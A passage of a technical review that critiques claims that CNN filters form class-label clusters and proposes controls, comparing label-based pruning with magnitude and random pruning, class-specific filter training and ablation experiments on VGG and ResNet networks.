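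Trained networks may also have few non-zero weights even before pruning. Caron, Morcos and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks with Self-Supervision*, found that only about 15% of the weights in deep CIFAR-10 networks were non-zero after training. In such a network, removing 90% of all weights at random leaves 10% of the non-zero ones, while removing the smallest 90% leaves about two-thirds of them. Caron and colleagues therefore made their random control remove the zero weights first. Kanter's group does not report doing this.

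The VGG-11 result is still informative. Pruning by shared labels did almost no damage. If the important connections were spread evenly over all pairs of filters, whatever their labels, it would have done as much damage as random pruning. So in the later layers of this network, the connections that matter mostly join filters with a label in common. This suggests that the class preference of those filters is related to what they contribute.

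The rule's success does not show that the network relies on clusters as such. If a wheel detector fed a vehicle detector, the two would share the labels automobile and truck, so the rule would keep the connection. The rule also works when each node has only one label, as in the fully connected layers of VGG-16, so its success is no more evidence of clusters than of single-class units.

To separate the effect of the labels from that of the rest of the procedure, a simple control would shuffle the lists of labels among the filters in each layer and then apply the same rule. Each layer would keep the same lists, and the rule would remove about as many connections as before, but the lists would no longer describe the filters they are assigned to.

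### Pruning by weight size

*Advanced deep architecture pruning using single filter performance* says in its abstract that its method outperforms other techniques at the same level of pruning, but it tests the method only against the two random techniques and a variant of the method itself. The most important missing comparison is with magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights.

Judging by the layer sizes, pruning by shared labels removes about 76% of the weights in VGG-11. Magnitude pruning removes at least as much from a similar network on an easier dataset. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018) reports that a VGG-19 classified 93.50% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly before pruning, 93.52% after losing 80% of its weights, and 93.34% after losing 95%. The network with 95% of its weights missing reached up to 93.63% when retrained from scratch.

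Other results point the same way:

- *SAFE* (2025) reports 92.5% on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-20 that had lost 95% of its weights to a refined form of magnitude pruning.
- *FGGP* (2024), a method that relies on gradients, removed almost all the weights of most filters in the later half of a VGG-19 without much loss of accuracy.

Kanter's group also prunes most heavily in the later half, so high pruning rates there are not unusual. However, a direct comparison would need the same network and the same 100 labels.

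Caron and colleagues found that a good pattern of connections need not come from class labels. They pruned one network while it learned to classify ImageNet pictures and others while they learned tasks that need no labels, such as recognising how far a picture had been rotated. They then gave each pattern of surviving connections new random weights and trained it on ImageNet labels. The patterns found without labels did about as well as those found with them, although they did worse when the networks started from weights saved early in the original training. The main result raises a different difficulty for Kanter's group, which presents its method as superior because it prunes according to the network's final classification.

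### Pruning by class

Several groups have used class information to prune networks without measuring clusters. Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) provide the most informative comparison in *Recovering from Random Pruning*. They took a VGG-16 trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and pruned it for use on only 52 of them. One of their criteria uses gradients to measure how strongly the loss on pictures of those 52 classes depends on each filter. They removed whole filters and retrained on the 52 classes. A network trained only on those classes from the start reached 0.87.

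| How the filters were ranked | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute weights | 0.867 | 0.823 | 0.729 |
| At random | 0.859 | 0.820 | 0.692 |
| Gradients, chosen classes only | 0.857 | 0.795 | 0.655 |
| Gradients, all classes | 0.849 | 0.793 | 0.634 |

The class-aware criterion did worse than chance, but slightly better than the same criterion without class information, so the poor result is probably due to the gradients rather than the use of class information. The sum of absolute weights did best of the four at every level.

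Randomly removing half of the filters from every layer here removed about 75% of the connections between layers, roughly the same share as in VGG-11, but accuracy fell by only 5 points, compared with 15 there. Mittal and colleagues attribute the recovery to plasticity, the ability of the remaining filters to take over when the network is retrained. They also retrained after pruning each layer and again at the end, and the surviving filters kept all their connections to one another. A random control's accuracy depends heavily on such details, so a gap of 0.76 to 0.61 cannot be interpreted without them.

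Work on restricted sets of classes also finds that networks need fewer units when they have fewer labels to distinguish. In *An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs* (2025), a VGG-16 pruned to a given level was less accurate the more classes it had to keep. *Designing Energy-Efficient Convolutional Neural Networks using Energy-Aware Pruning* (2016) cut the number of target classes from 1,000 to 100 and then to 10, using either ten random classes or ten breeds of dog. Its results suggest that the number of classes matters more for pruning than which classes they are. Every view of what units do predicts that a network needs fewer units for fewer labels, so these results don't favour one view over another.

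### Assigning labels before training

Pruning by shared labels normally requires a trained network, since the clusters must exist before anyone can measure them. *Advanced deep architecture pruning using single filter performance* also describes pruning before training. The researchers gave every filter in an untrained VGG-11 an arbitrary list of labels, with each label appearing about equally often in a layer. They removed all connections between filters with no label in common, then trained the reduced network.

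The final accuracy was 0.757, almost the same as the full network's. Extending the scheme down to layer 2 lowered it only to 0.75.

| Layer | Labels assigned to each filter | Readout accuracy, assigned labels | Readout accuracy, labels measured after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 11 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 9 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
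| 10 | 7 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

A readout on layer 9 labels fewer than a quarter of the pictures correctly, yet layer 10, which receives only layer 9's output, supports an accuracy of 0.76. Layer 9 must therefore contain the information in a form that the trained readout couldn't use. The group attributes the drop after layer 5 to the pruning, which begins there. Pruning doesn't explain how the network recovers in a single step at the end.

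This result is hard to reconcile with the group's general account, in which accuracy comes from a signal that gets cleaner from layer to layer, because this network reaches the same accuracy without that progression. Ordinary networks may still work that way, but high accuracy doesn't require it.

It is also unclear whether the filters came to favour their assigned labels. The group doesn't report the filters' single-unit matrices, and the poor readouts of layers 6 to 9 make it doubtful in those layers. The lists affect training only through which connections are missing. A list refers directly to real classes only in layer 10, where each filter connects only to the outputs for its seven labels. In the layers below, it mainly determines which filters can send signals to which.

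Showing that the labels matter would require training the same network from scratch with an equally sparse random pattern. Kanter's group instead pruned its random controls after training and retrained them only briefly, which damages a network much more. *Why Random Pruning Is All We Need to Start Sparse* (2022) trained randomly pruned networks from scratch. With 90% of its weights missing, a ResNet-18 reached 94.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the missing weights were distributed suitably over the layers, and 92.9% when every layer lost the same share. With 99% missing, it reached 90.8% and 84.7% respectively. A random pattern might therefore do about as well as the assigned labels in VGG-11 if it removes the same share of each layer's connections as the labels do.

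### Networks with filters for particular classes

In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) went further and trained filters in the last convolutional layer to respond to particular classes. They gave each filter a gate for every class, with a value between 0 and 1 that was learned along with the network's weights. In one of every three epochs of CIFAR-10 training, the network multiplied each filter's output by its gate for the picture's correct class, so a filter could contribute only to classes for which its gate was open. A penalty kept most gates closed. The finished network classified new pictures without the gates.

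A ResNet-20 trained this way reached an accuracy of 0.919 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.917 for ordinary training. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 reached 0.678, compared with 0.698. Making filters nearly single-class therefore didn't reduce accuracy with ten classes, but reduced it by about two percentage points with 1,000. The effect was smaller than Leavitt and Morcos found when they rewarded selectivity throughout a network, perhaps because Liang and colleagues changed only one layer and let similar classes share filters. In a typical CIFAR-10 network, each class had about six of the layer's 64 filters to itself, and classes shared the remaining four.

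In their most useful experiment for this question, they removed filters from both kinds of network. The specially trained network could no longer recognise airplanes after they removed the filters that its gates tied to airplanes, but an ordinary ResNet-20 still could after they removed the 10% of filters with the highest average activation for airplanes.

This result is good evidence against single-class filters in the ordinary network, but it is no evidence against clusters. If the network's 64 filters were divided among ten classes, removing the six or so that respond most to airplanes should have removed nearly all of the airplane filters. If each filter had three labels instead, about 19 filters would have airplane in their cluster, and about 13 of those would remain. Filters that detect features shared between classes could similarly leave others that help the network recognise airplanes.

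*Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (Loverich, 2026) describes a network in which every neuron in every trained layer has a fixed class. The network's answer is the class whose neurons are most active across all layers. Training uses no backpropagation. When the network is wrong or not clearly right about a picture, training strengthens the inputs of neurons assigned to the correct class and weakens the inputs of neurons assigned to the strongest wrong class.

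Such networks correctly classify 80.7% of CIFAR-10 pictures with three convolutional layers, and 98.1% of MNIST's handwritten digits with three fully connected layers. VGG-16 does much better on CIFAR-10, but the training methods differ too much to attribute the gap to assigning classes. Loverich also cites a score of 80.75% for a method that learns its features without labels, then trains a linear classifier on them.

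Using only the activity of its first layer, the CIFAR-10 network is right 11% of the time, barely better than guessing. The second layer alone gives 33% and the third 72%. The activity of a first-layer neuron assigned to "cat" is therefore almost no evidence that an image shows a cat. The neuron is useful because later neurons can combine its output with that of neurons assigned to other classes, and Loverich leaves all those connections in place. Even in a network built around class assignments, the assigned class is a poor description of what an early neuron detects.

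These networks show that a classifier can work with filters dedicated to one class or a few, but not that ordinary classifiers work this way. Liang and colleagues needed gates and a penalty to produce their filters, and the ordinary ResNet-20 responded differently to the same kind of damage. Similarly, the VGG-11 with assigned labels shows only that a network can tolerate a connection pattern based on label lists. Testing whether VGG-16 relies on the clusters it forms by itself requires damaging an ordinary trained copy.

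### The experiment that would decide

The direct test is to switch off every filter whose cluster contains a given label, then measure accuracy on each label. For ships, this would remove about 150 of the 512 filters in layer 13 of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. When Tzach and colleagues removed about that many at random, accuracy stayed at about 94%. If the network relies on the clusters, removing the ship filters should ruin its recognition of ships but barely affect the other labels. Each of those would lose about 22% of the filters that favour it, compared with an average of 29% in a random removal of the same size. The test should not include retraining, which might let the remaining filters take over the lost function.

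*Orthogonal Soft Pruning for Efficient Class Unlearning* (2025) describes a related method for making a network forget a class. The method ranks filters by how much more strongly they respond to that class than to the others, then suppresses the top fraction. This selects the filters most specific to one class, so it might miss a filter that responds most strongly to ships, automobiles and dogs.

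A collapse in ship recognition would not be enough by itself. A filter counts ship as part of its cluster only if it adds substantially to the ship output when a ship is shown, so removing all such filters from the last layer is almost bound to hurt. The controls have to match the removed filters in everything except their clusters:

- **Equally strong filters without ship.** These should have the same average activation and the same size of weights. They show how much damage comes from losing strong filters of any kind.
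- **The filters with the largest weights to ship.** One would take the same number and ignore clusters. If removing them does as much damage to ships, weight size is a sufficient explanation.
- **The filters most active for ships.** Again one would ignore clusters. If they matter just as much, the network depends on activity for ships, and the readout weights used to define the clusters add nothing.

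The test would be more informative in layer 7 or 10, with the network's own later layers left in place. Kanter's group measures the clusters there through a readout that is not part of the original network, and the later layers may use the filters quite differently. If the damage still matched the clusters, the readout could not be the cause.

A further experiment could test whether filters serve clusters or single classes. Of the 150 or so filters with ship in their cluster, ship should be the strongest label in about 50 and the second or third in about 100. The experiment would switch off 50 filters from each group in separate runs, after matching them for how much they add to the ship output. If filters serve only their strongest class, switching off the second group should hardly affect ship recognition. If they serve the whole cluster, switching off either group should do about the same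 damage.
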